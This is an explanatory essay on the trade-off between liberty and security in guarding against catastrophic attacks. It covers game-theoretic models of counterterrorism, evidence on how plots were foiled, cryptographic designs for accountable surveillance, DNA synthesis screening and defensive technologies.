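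Holmes thought that people who say no rule can fit an unprecedented threat confuse novelty with urgency. Firefighters can follow a drill because house fires, though urgent, are familiar. Nuclear terrorism is unfamiliar, but the threat will last for decades, so officials have time to consult. For threats like this, he wanted rules about how to decide, like the rule that a patient should get a second opinion before major surgery. He accepted that secrecy and speed may help officials carry out a policy, but thought they probably do more harm than good when officials are making one.

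The hospital analogy supports some checks better than others. The nurses' routine takes seconds, and they check each other without waiting for anyone outside the hospital. Their example is a good argument for a second official on the line, but a weaker one for requiring a vote in Congress. Hospitals could also refine the routine over many transfusions, while a guardian against catastrophe can't learn from repeated catastrophes. A check can also do harm. The surgeon complained that a federal office had stopped use of the checklist on the grounds that it violated patients' and staff members' right to informed consent.

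### Vermeule's frontier

Posner and Vermeule, who wanted judges to defer to the government in emergencies, described the tradeoff between liberty and security as a curve they called a frontier. A government below the frontier can increase both, but once it reaches the frontier, it can increase one only by reducing the other. In *Security and Liberty* (2014), Vermeule replies to critics that showing that some policies fall below the frontier does not refute the idea of a frontier.

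This is logically correct, and it applies to Holmes, who conceded that the idea of a trade-off had some merit. But it also makes the idea much less useful. If a government may be anywhere below the frontier, knowing that a frontier exists doesn't help anyone determine whether a particular warrant requirement reduces safety. The blog post *On trading off security and liberty* (2011) objected that it may be impossible to tell where the frontier is, and that the real one may not be a smooth curve, so at some points a drastic loss of liberty might add very little security.

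Posner and Vermeule also made a stronger claim in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), writing that a "rational and well-functioning government" will already be on the frontier. If so, any new check would reduce security. But the political scientist Tiberiu Dragu built two models in which rational officials who want to prevent attacks still end up below the frontier.

### Why an agency may want powers that don't help

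The first model, from Dragu's *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (2011), is a contest between an antiterrorist agency and a terrorist organization. Each chooses how much effort to exert, taking the other's choice into account. Dragu found that weakening privacy protections does not necessarily make an attack less likely, and that the agency will always want less privacy, even when that would make attacks more likely.

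An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose terrorists start ten plots a year. The agency loses 1 unit for each plot that succeeds, and stopping a share *e* of the plots takes (25/3)*e*² units of effort. The agency does best by stopping 60 per cent, so four plots succeed. Then the government weakens privacy, which deters some terrorists, so they start only eight plots. With fewer plots to stop, the agency puts in less effort.

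| | Plots | Share stopped | Successful attacks | Cost of effort | Agency's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong privacy | 10 | 60% | 4.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| Weak privacy | 8 | 48% | 4.16 | 1.92 | 6.08 |

The agency gains from weaker privacy although slightly more attacks succeed, because its work has become easier.

The example depends on the agency wanting to limit its own effort, being free to do less, and having different priorities from the public. The public also benefits when the agency does less, since the money can go elsewhere, so in the example it is worse off only if it minds an attack more than 6.75 times as much as the agency does (1.08 ÷ 0.16). An agency whose leaders would lose their jobs after any successful attack might not reduce its effort at all.

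An agency could also want useless powers because its superiors can't count the attacks it prevents, and so reward visible activity such as searches and arrests. In either case, the agency would probably request a new power even if it made no one safer, so the request is weak evidence that the power would help.

### When a limit brings more help

In the second model, the government is too active rather than too relaxed. *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (Dragu and Polborn, 2014) adds a community of people who live near potential terrorists and can report them or talk them out of violence. The government chooses a level *s* of repressive measures, such as ethnic profiling or surveillance of religious groups, and the community chooses how much help *i* to give. Both make an attack less likely, but the community is less willing to help a more repressive government. Voters see only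 whether an attack happens, and are more likely to re-elect the government if none does.

Some evidence supports the assumption about voters. Dragu and Polborn cited a study of more than 800 elections in 115 countries between 1968 and 2002. Terrorist attacks without casualties raised the probability of a change of government by 1.3 per cent, while attacks with at least one casualty raised it by 20.3 per cent.

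Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is

0.6 − 0.1*s* − 0.2*i*

and that the community's best response is *i* = 2 − 0.5*s*². Left alone, the government chooses *s* = 1, where a little more repression would cost it as much as it gained. If voters become more frightened and its stake in preventing an attack rises by half, it chooses 1.5. The last column shows what happens if the community knows nothing and its help is worthless.

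| | *s* | *i* | Chance of attack | Chance if the community can't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repressive measures | 0 | 2 | 20% | 60% |
| Legal limit | 0.5 | 1.875 | 17.5% | 55% |
| Government free to choose | 1 | 1.5 | 20% | 50% |
| Free to choose, under more pressure from voters | 1.5 | 0.875 | 27.5% | 45% |

The government does not hold back on its own because the community cannot see what it does and reacts only to what it expects. If the community expects a level of 1 and the government quietly drops to 0.5, the community helps no more than before, and the chance of an attack rises to 25 per cent. The government can win more help only by convincing the community in advance that it will hold back. A known legal limit can do this, and it leaves even the government better off.

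In general, pressure from voters makes an attack more likely if

*p*ₛ / *p*ᵢ² < *r* / *k*

Here *p*ₛ and *p*ᵢ are how much another unit of repression or help, respectively, lowers the chance of an attack, *r* is how quickly repression erodes the community's concern, and *k* is how quickly the community's costs rise and its returns diminish. In the example, the left side is 0.1/0.2², or 2.5, and the right side is 5*s*. Increasing repression beyond 0.5 therefore makes an attack more likely.

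Dragu and Polborn proved that a suitable limit exists whenever repression reduces cooperation in this way. The result also holds if the community sees the government's actions imperfectly, or if everyone is slightly unsure where the limit lies. But the limit has to be in the right range. In the example, a ban on all such measures protects people no better than no limit. The theory also doesn't support secret limits, or limits that the community thinks the government ignores. The court's interpretation of Section 215 could not have reassured anyone because it was secret.

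They concluded that officials who want discretionary powers should have to prove that the powers work. *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (2015), a summary on the AJPS website, makes the same point. The last column of the table is a reason for caution, because if nobody near the plotter knows anything, every limit makes an attack more likely, and the balance image is correct after all.

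### How investigators found real plots

Past plots can partly show how much the people around a plotter know. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) uses public accounts of 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009. It includes both completed attacks and foiled plots, but excludes hoaxes and cases that ended in acquittal. In more than 80 per cent of the foiled plots, the first clue came from law enforcement or the public. Tips from the public and informants exposed about 40 per cent of the foiled plots, and police uncovered nearly one in five while investigating what looked like ordinary crimes.

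Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, reached a similar conclusion from his study of unsuccessful attacks. Agencies usually stopped a plot because they had precise information about a particular group, most often from ground-level domestic security work. They rarely stopped one because a brilliant analyst had connected scattered clues.

*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), by the think tank New America, examined how investigations began into 225 people whom American authorities had charged with terrorism since September 2001. Al-Qaeda or similar groups had recruited or inspired all of them. According to the passage quoted by Lawfare, a national security website, most of the investigations began with traditional methods such as informants, community tips and targeted intelligence operations. New America credited the bulk collection of phone records with at most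 1.8 per cent.

Another article on Lawfare called the report "fatally flawed". One clear weakness is that public records did not reveal what started the investigation in 28 per cent of cases. If bulk phone records had started all of those investigations, they would account for nearly 30 per cent of all the cases. This is very unlikely, because the oversight board that read the classified files found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference.

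All these studies are biased toward methods that become public, such as a neighbor's phone call that appears in court papers, over those an agency may hide, such as an intercept. The Belfer Center noted that intelligence successes get less publicity than failures. *Stopping Domestic Terror*, in The American Prospect, reported that Strom's team acknowledged it might have underestimated the intelligence agencies for this reason.

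The studies also count where clues came from under the powers agencies already had, so they cannot show how many more plots an agency with greater powers would have found. They are fairly good evidence that bulk collection was not essential, but they give no reason to doubt the value of wiretapping a suspect with a warrant, which is a traditional method.

### Whether fair treatment brings more tips

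Strom and colleagues recommended that police avoid ethnic and religious profiling because it endangers the trust that tips depend on, but their data on plots did not test this. The best-known evidence comes from surveys by Tom Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq, which Dragu and Polborn used to support their model. In 2009, Tyler's team interviewed 300 Muslim Americans in New York about how the police behaved and whether the interviewees would help them, for example by reporting a possible terrorist. Willingness to cooperate was associated mainly with whether people thought the police acted fairly. A later survey of Muslims in London also linked perceived fairness to cooperation.

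These surveys measure what people said they would do. Someone who already trusts the government may both describe the police as fair and say they would help, without one causing the other. Very few respondents would ever have known about a plot.

Records of emergency calls measure behavior more directly. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) studied calls in Milwaukee after a newspaper reported that police officers had beaten an unarmed black man, Frank Jude. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls over the following year, mostly in black neighborhoods. Zoorob (2020) reanalyzed the data and argued that the apparent fall depended on an unusual spike in calls just before the story. The original researchers disputed this argument.

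A randomized trial gives better evidence on whether treating people fairly makes policing less effective. Weisburd and colleagues (2022) assigned 28 officers in three American cities to patrol high-crime streets, and gave half of them a week's training in treating people fairly. The trained officers made over 60 per cent fewer arrests, and crime on their streets fell by 14 per cent relative to the others. Residents were less likely to say that the police harassed people, though their views of police legitimacy did not clearly improve. Fairer policing did not make the streets less safe here, but the trial does not establish that it reduced crime by winning people's trust, and it tested training rather than legal limits.

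LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) studied six British measures against terrorism in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992, including crackdowns. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, clearly reduced the risk of further attacks. Overall, they found more support for the view that such measures provoke a backlash. Northern Ireland is a favorable case for Dragu and Polborn's theory because the militants needed the support of a large minority, whereas a tiny cult or a man working alone needs much less support.

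### Emergency powers and disaster deaths

Natural disasters let researchers study emergency powers without a human enemy who reacts to those powers. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2021), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored how much additional power each country's constitution gives the executive in an emergency, then compared the scores with deaths from natural disasters, adjusting for the disasters' severity. Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power had more deaths.

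They had not expected this result, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power. But countries with poor administration, or a history of coups, may both write stronger emergency clauses and build weaker houses. A government may also never use the powers its constitution grants. The study therefore can't establish that emergency powers cause deaths, but it is evidence against the assumption that giving the executive more power in a crisis reliably saves lives.

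### Too many alarms

Checks may also help a guardian decide where to look. Take the earlier example of 8,000 dangerous people among eight billion, and suppose that a screening system flags all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, so a flagged person would have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous.

Suppose the guardian has enough investigators to examine 100,000 people thoroughly each year. If it picks those people at random from everyone the system has flagged, it will find about 100 of the 8,000.

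Suppose instead that a reviewer first has to agree that there are grounds for suspicion. The reviewer rejects 99 per cent of the false alarms, but also 10 per cent of the real cases. That leaves about 80,000 innocent people and 7,200 dangerous ones. The investigators can examine all of them, so they find 7,200 dangerous people instead of 100, which makes the guardian 72 times as effective in this example.

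The reviewer could be a judge or another official in the same agency. An agency that wanted to be effective would presumably set up its own review. An outsider is useful mainly because an agency's own reviewers may share its assumptions or fear its leaders. The example also requires the reviewer to notice things the software missed. If both react to the same sign, such as a chemical purchase, the review adds very little.

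Reviewing 8 million cases would also be expensive. At one hour each, it would take about 4,000 full-time reviewers.

### When a single miss is fatal

The reviewer in the example lets 800 dangerous people go. If each of them could kill a few dozen people, that would be terrible, but far better than missing 7,900. If any one of them could devastate civilization, missing 800 would be almost as disastrous as missing 7,900. The guardian would then need far more investigators, a much better test, or some way of keeping the weapon out of people's hands.

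The studies of real plots cannot show that any guardian is good enough for this task. The authorities did not stop all of Strom's 86 plots, but even a perfect record would be consistent with a system that misses 3.4 per cent of plots, which would have a 5 per cent chance of stopping 86 in a row (0.966⁸⁶). In the earlier example with 8,000 attackers, the guardian had to miss no more than about one in 800,000. No record of ordinary terrorism is long enough to distinguish between these two rates.

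Neither supporters nor opponents of checks can point to a police force, checked or unchecked, that has achieved such reliability. Neighbors, lawyers and journalists noticed Aum Shinrikyo, the closest case to a catastrophic attacker, and even careless policing disrupted its work. But it was a large organization with factories, and Strom and colleagues found that people acting alone carried out their planned attacks nearly twice as often as groups did.

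Whether all the other findings apply depends on the weapon. Officials trying to prevent a billion deaths would be under at least as much pressure as Holmes's nurses, so they would still need rules to catch their mistakes. An agency would still have reasons to ask for more power than it needs. But the argument that restraint brings in tips holds only if someone knows enough to give one. If making a germ takes a skilled team and a laboratory, colleagues and suppliers may become suspicious, and they are more likely to speak up if they trust the authorities. There may be nobody to report a person who can make a bomb alone at the kitchen sink in an afternoon.

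## Designs for a guardian that is both strong and checked

A guardian that cannot count on tips has to search among people who have done nothing wrong, control something an attacker needs, or rely on defences that limit the damage. Researchers have proposed ways to do each with less risk of abuse. How well a proposal works depends on its technology and on who can change its rules, who controls its hardware, and what happens if the people who must give permission conspire or refuse.

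### Searches that reveal only a match

A bomb-sniffing dog can alert its handler to a dangerous bag without revealing what else is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an example of structured transparency, an arrangement that controls who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. Police evidence usually reveals more than the police need. A video that places a suspect in a shop also shows the other customers, and once the police have a copy, only the threat of punishment keeps them from using it for something else. An overseer checking how they used the video has to watch it too, and could also misuse it.

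Encryption can get around some of these problems, including one that arose when the FBI investigated a series of bank robberies. The FBI obtained records of about 150,000 people whose phones had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. Only one phone had been near all three, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. But the FBI now had everyone else's numbers, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it kept or shared them.

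Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, built software that finds the one phone without revealing the others. With three agencies taking part, it works like this:

1. Each phone number starts out locked with all three agencies' keys. The locking is random, so the same number looks different on each bank's list and nobody can match the lists.
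2. Each agency in turn removes its own random lock and adds a temporary one that always turns the same number into the same code. It still cannot read the number, because the other agencies' locks remain.
3. Once all three have done this, a phone that was near all three banks has the same code on all three lists.
4. The agencies remove their temporary locks from the matching codes only. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the results.

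The search took about ten and a half minutes on 150,000 records, which is fast enough for almost any plot that a guardian learns of a few hours before the attack. Such software mainly reduces abuse, but it might also help find plotters if agencies that refuse to share their files agreed to compare them in encrypted form. It needs something to match, though, so it would not have connected Moussaoui to the FBI's Phoenix memo about flight students, which did not name him.

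The encryption would work equally well if the agencies searched for phones that had been near three protests instead of three banks. Trask and colleagues acknowledged that such tools are "morally agnostic" and serve the aims of whoever designs the system. Segal and colleagues wanted the search procedures to be public so that citizens could challenge them, while the targets stayed secret. But a government that controlled all three agencies could order them to unlock every number. It could also bypass the software and order the phone companies to hand over the original records, which they still have.

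### Proving that secret orders followed the rules

Encryption can also let the public check some of what closed courts and agencies do. In Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh describe a system in which an investigator cannot read a company's record until a court has approved an order for it and published that order in sealed form. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal it to show which record it covered.

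*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) is about American court orders for emails and similar data. Many of these orders stay sealed indefinitely because courts forget about them. In the paper's design, a judge who signs an order also posts a "commitment", a string of characters computed from the order, on a public list from which nobody can delete anything. The commitment reveals nothing about the order but matches no other, so when the secrecy expires, anyone can check that the court has released the real document.

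The agency then sends its request to the company and posts a commitment to the request, along with a zero-knowledge argument, which lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. The argument might show that the email address in the request matches the one in the judge's order, without revealing the address. The company does the same for the data it hands over. A list of these postings would have hindered a Brooklyn prosecutor who spied on a love interest for about a year by forging judges' signatures, because no judge would have posted a matching order.

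Judges could also publish a combined total without revealing their individual figures. Suppose one judge has approved 7 orders and another 4. Only the last two digits of any sum count. The first judge splits 7 into 58, 21 and 28, which add up to 107. The second splits 4 into 90, 3 and 11, which add up to 104. Each of three servers gets one number from each judge and reports only the sum: 148, 24 and 39. These add up to 211, and the last two digits give the total, 11. No server can work out either judge's figure on its own. Frankle and colleagues designed a more elaborate version for the roughly 900 federal judges, with servers at twelve appeals courts.

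The main weakness is that an agency and a company can collude by both posting nothing, which leaves no trace on the list. Frankle and colleagues relied on a judge to notice the missing entries when prosecutors use the data as evidence. But an agency that wants to intimidate an opponent, as the FBI did with Martin Luther King, doesn't need to go to court.

The calculations also cannot show that officials told the judge the truth. The Carter Page wiretaps would have passed such a test, since the FBI had real court orders for them. So would much of the phone records program, which the surveillance court had approved under a secret reading of the law. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposed similar proofs for cases where the law itself is secret. The public could then confirm that officials had followed a rule, but could not tell whether it would have accepted that rule.

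In 2018 the researchers were considering a prototype with particular federal judges, according to MIT CSAIL. Eight years later, American courts are still far from using such a system. In *WarrInt*, Ukani, Greer and colleagues describe warrants as a mixture of paper and PDF files with no built-in way to detect a forgery. In 2023 Verizon gave a woman's address to her stalker after receiving a fake search warrant. An ordinary digital signature would not solve this, because clerks add case numbers and stamps after the judge has signed, and many documents are still printed and scanned. The WarrInt prototype works with paper and caught every forgery in its tests, but it would not catch a real warrant that an agent had obtained by lying.

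### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen has asked whether a surveillance system could prevent catastrophes while protecting liberty at least as well as current arrangements do. He called such a system "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provable" he meant very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. For example, a proof can show that software reveals only matches, but not that nobody has hidden a second camera in the room.

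He was encouraged that so little effort has gone into designing existing systems well. Agencies usually build them without much outside oversight, rarely divide the work among people with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He also observed that Apple has far more information about him than East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about the typical citizen, yet companies like Apple seem to have done much less harm.

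But a guardian, unlike Apple, would have the power to arrest people. Apple's customers can also buy another phone, while competition among guardians may be hard to arrange, since Nielsen himself thought that surveillance tends naturally toward monopoly. He set a goal for researchers and left the design for later, including who could change the rules and who would hold the keys.

### Systems built in advance and left switched off

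With the standby capacity Bostrom suggested, a guardian would have its surveillance system ready before a new weapon appeared. This would reduce the risk of missing an attack even if nobody used the system in ordinary times.

Julian Sanchez, whose warning about home cameras Bostrom quoted, had earlier compared two societies in *Architecture Matters* (Cato Unbound, 2010). In one, police must go through a legal process before installing cameras in a private home. In the other, every home is required to have cameras, and police must go through the same process before switching them on. The law is equally strict in both, but a government that ignores the law can do far more harm in the second. If installing cameras took ten hours of police work per home, equipping a million homes would take 5,000 officers a full year, and some of them might refuse or talk to a reporter. Switching on existing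 cameras might take one technician an afternoon.

Sprint's experience supports him. The phone company gave police a website where they could request phones' locations, and in about a year it received 8 million requests. An executive said his staff could never have handled so many themselves. One investigation can produce many requests for the same phone, so the number of people tracked was probably much smaller. Even so, the website weakened a legal limit that had depended partly on how much work each request took, although the law had not changed.

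Bostrom quoted a warning that Sanchez had published in a 2013 post for the Cato Institute. Salon reprinted it as *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013), a phrase Bostrom later used for the same danger. Bostrom's answer was to require permission from several independent parties before the system could operate. He thought there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that was both effective and hard to misuse, but he did not estimate how likely anyone was to achieve it.

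The number of permissions required matters a great deal. Suppose five people each hold part of the key. In a real emergency, each has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable and agreeing. If a government wants to abuse the system, each has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating.

| Permissions needed | Chance of starting in a real emergency | Chance of starting for an abusive government |
|---|---|---|
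| 1 of 5 | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of the five key holders to agree works well on both counts, while requiring all five lets one missing or stubborn person block the system. But the figures depend on the key holders deciding independently. If they all sat on a federal board whose members the president could replace, he could pick five people who would agree. Judges, opposition leaders or foreign governments would be harder to replace, though they might also refuse more often in a real emergency.

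Another approach is to choose key holders at random and hide who they are. In one scheme for unlocking phones, each phone secretly picks other people's phones as its delegates, and police need approval from a group of custodians before they can find the delegates. This makes it hard to bribe them in advance, but finding them uses up warning time.

Keys protect video only within the system that requires them. Whoever maintains the cameras could install an update that sends a second copy elsewhere, and the key holders might never know. Outsiders would therefore have to inspect the hardware and approve the updates. A simpler safeguard would be a physical cover on each camera, which households would remove after a public announcement. Nobody could start that system in secret, and a government could not start it at all if most people refused. But plotters would leave their covers on, and the police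 would have to visit every home where the camera was still covered.

### Control of scarce inputs

A guardian needs much less power if a weapon depends on something rare. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought that someone who already had the plutonium could make a crude bomb fairly simply. Nielsen considered it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium and that a treaty controls its distribution. Inspectors can watch reactors and stockpiles without searching people's homes. As far as anyone knows, only states have ever had nuclear weapons. These controls are much weaker against a government that runs its own reactors and turns inspectors away.

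Made-to-order DNA could be a similar bottleneck for engineered germs. Laboratories can order it online or make it on their own machines. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that will require federally funded researchers to buy the DNA and the machines from approved suppliers. These suppliers must check who their customers are and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Both steps had been voluntary. The rules take effect in stages, ending around 11 October 2027.

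The policy has large gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in Science. It applies only to federally funded researchers in the United States, and it does not cover machines that laboratories already own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must oversee it but may not have enough funding. The biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that suppliers who each see only part of an order may not recognize what it is for. The suppliers might be able to solve this by comparing encrypted orders, as the agencies did with the phone lists, without revealing their customers' business to each other.

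The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization in Washington, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could use existing text to extend screening beyond federal grantees. Before the policy came out, Hopkins (2026) suggested in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might adopt American screening rules to keep their American customers, which would spread the rules without a treaty. She also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them.

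*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those would catch a particular dangerous order, so that 72 per cent of all suppliers would refuse it. If someone approached three suppliers at random, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would fill the order (1 − 0.72³), but a 98 per cent chance that at least one would refuse it (1 − 0.28³). Screening at this level would be better at detecting an attempt to buy dangerous sequences than at blocking it. Detection would help only if suppliers reported their refusals and the police acted before the parcel arrived.

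Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax. This secrecy is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public to judge how well the system works. An inspector could reduce this problem by testing suppliers and publishing only the overall results.

AI tools may help attackers get around screening. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one response, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that adds a hidden mark to AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The mark could help a supplier recognize designs from tools that use it, but an attacker could choose a tool that does not.

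Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, so that nobody else would need a DNA machine. The guardian would then only have to watch those companies. Officials could still abuse this power by telling the companies to refuse a scientist they disliked, but the scientist would know about the refusal and could appeal. Every machine sold to a laboratory makes this kind of control harder. If DNA machines became as common as printers, the guardian would have to watch all their owners, just as it would have to watch anyone with glass, metal and a battery in the easy nukes story.

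### Defences that make a miss survivable

A guardian has to be almost perfect if a single successful attack could devastate civilization. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has called for faster work on technologies that protect people, an approach he named d/acc, for "defensive acceleration". Nielsen pointed out that d/acc overlaps considerably with Bostrom's advice to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Protective technologies reduce the harm from attacks the guardian misses, so the guardian can be weaker.

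Suppose each person who catches a new germ infects three others. If air filters, masks and vaccines cut transmission by 70 per cent, each infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. A release that infects 100 people then leads to about 1,000 cases in total, or 100/(1 − 0.9). If 8,000 people attempted such an attack and the guardian stopped 99 per cent of them, the other 80 releases would cause about 80,000 cases, a disaster that civilization could survive.

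Many of these defences are also hard to abuse. An air filter does not identify anyone, and nobody has to decide who is dangerous before switching it on. Contact tracing is easier to abuse because it shows the authorities who has met whom.

王 reported that the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall called DNA screening only one tool among many and wanted more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that the ways AI could improve biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as the ways it threatens it.

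The difficulty is getting someone to pay. A building's owner pays for its filters, but much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere whom its occupants would otherwise have infected. Nielsen thought that neither Buterin nor Bostrom had solved this problem, and mentioned new financial instruments and taxes on harmful technologies as possible remedies. He also worried that answering every technological danger with more technology gives more power to the people who design it. For instance, a government that depended on one company for its vaccines would struggle to regulate it.

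Defences also have to be in place before an attack. A vaccine designed after a germ is released may take months to reach most people, so air filters and stockpiled masks would have to slow its spread in the meantime. Filters and vaccines would be useless against nuclear weapons that were easy to make, and the guardian would still have to find the people planning to use them.
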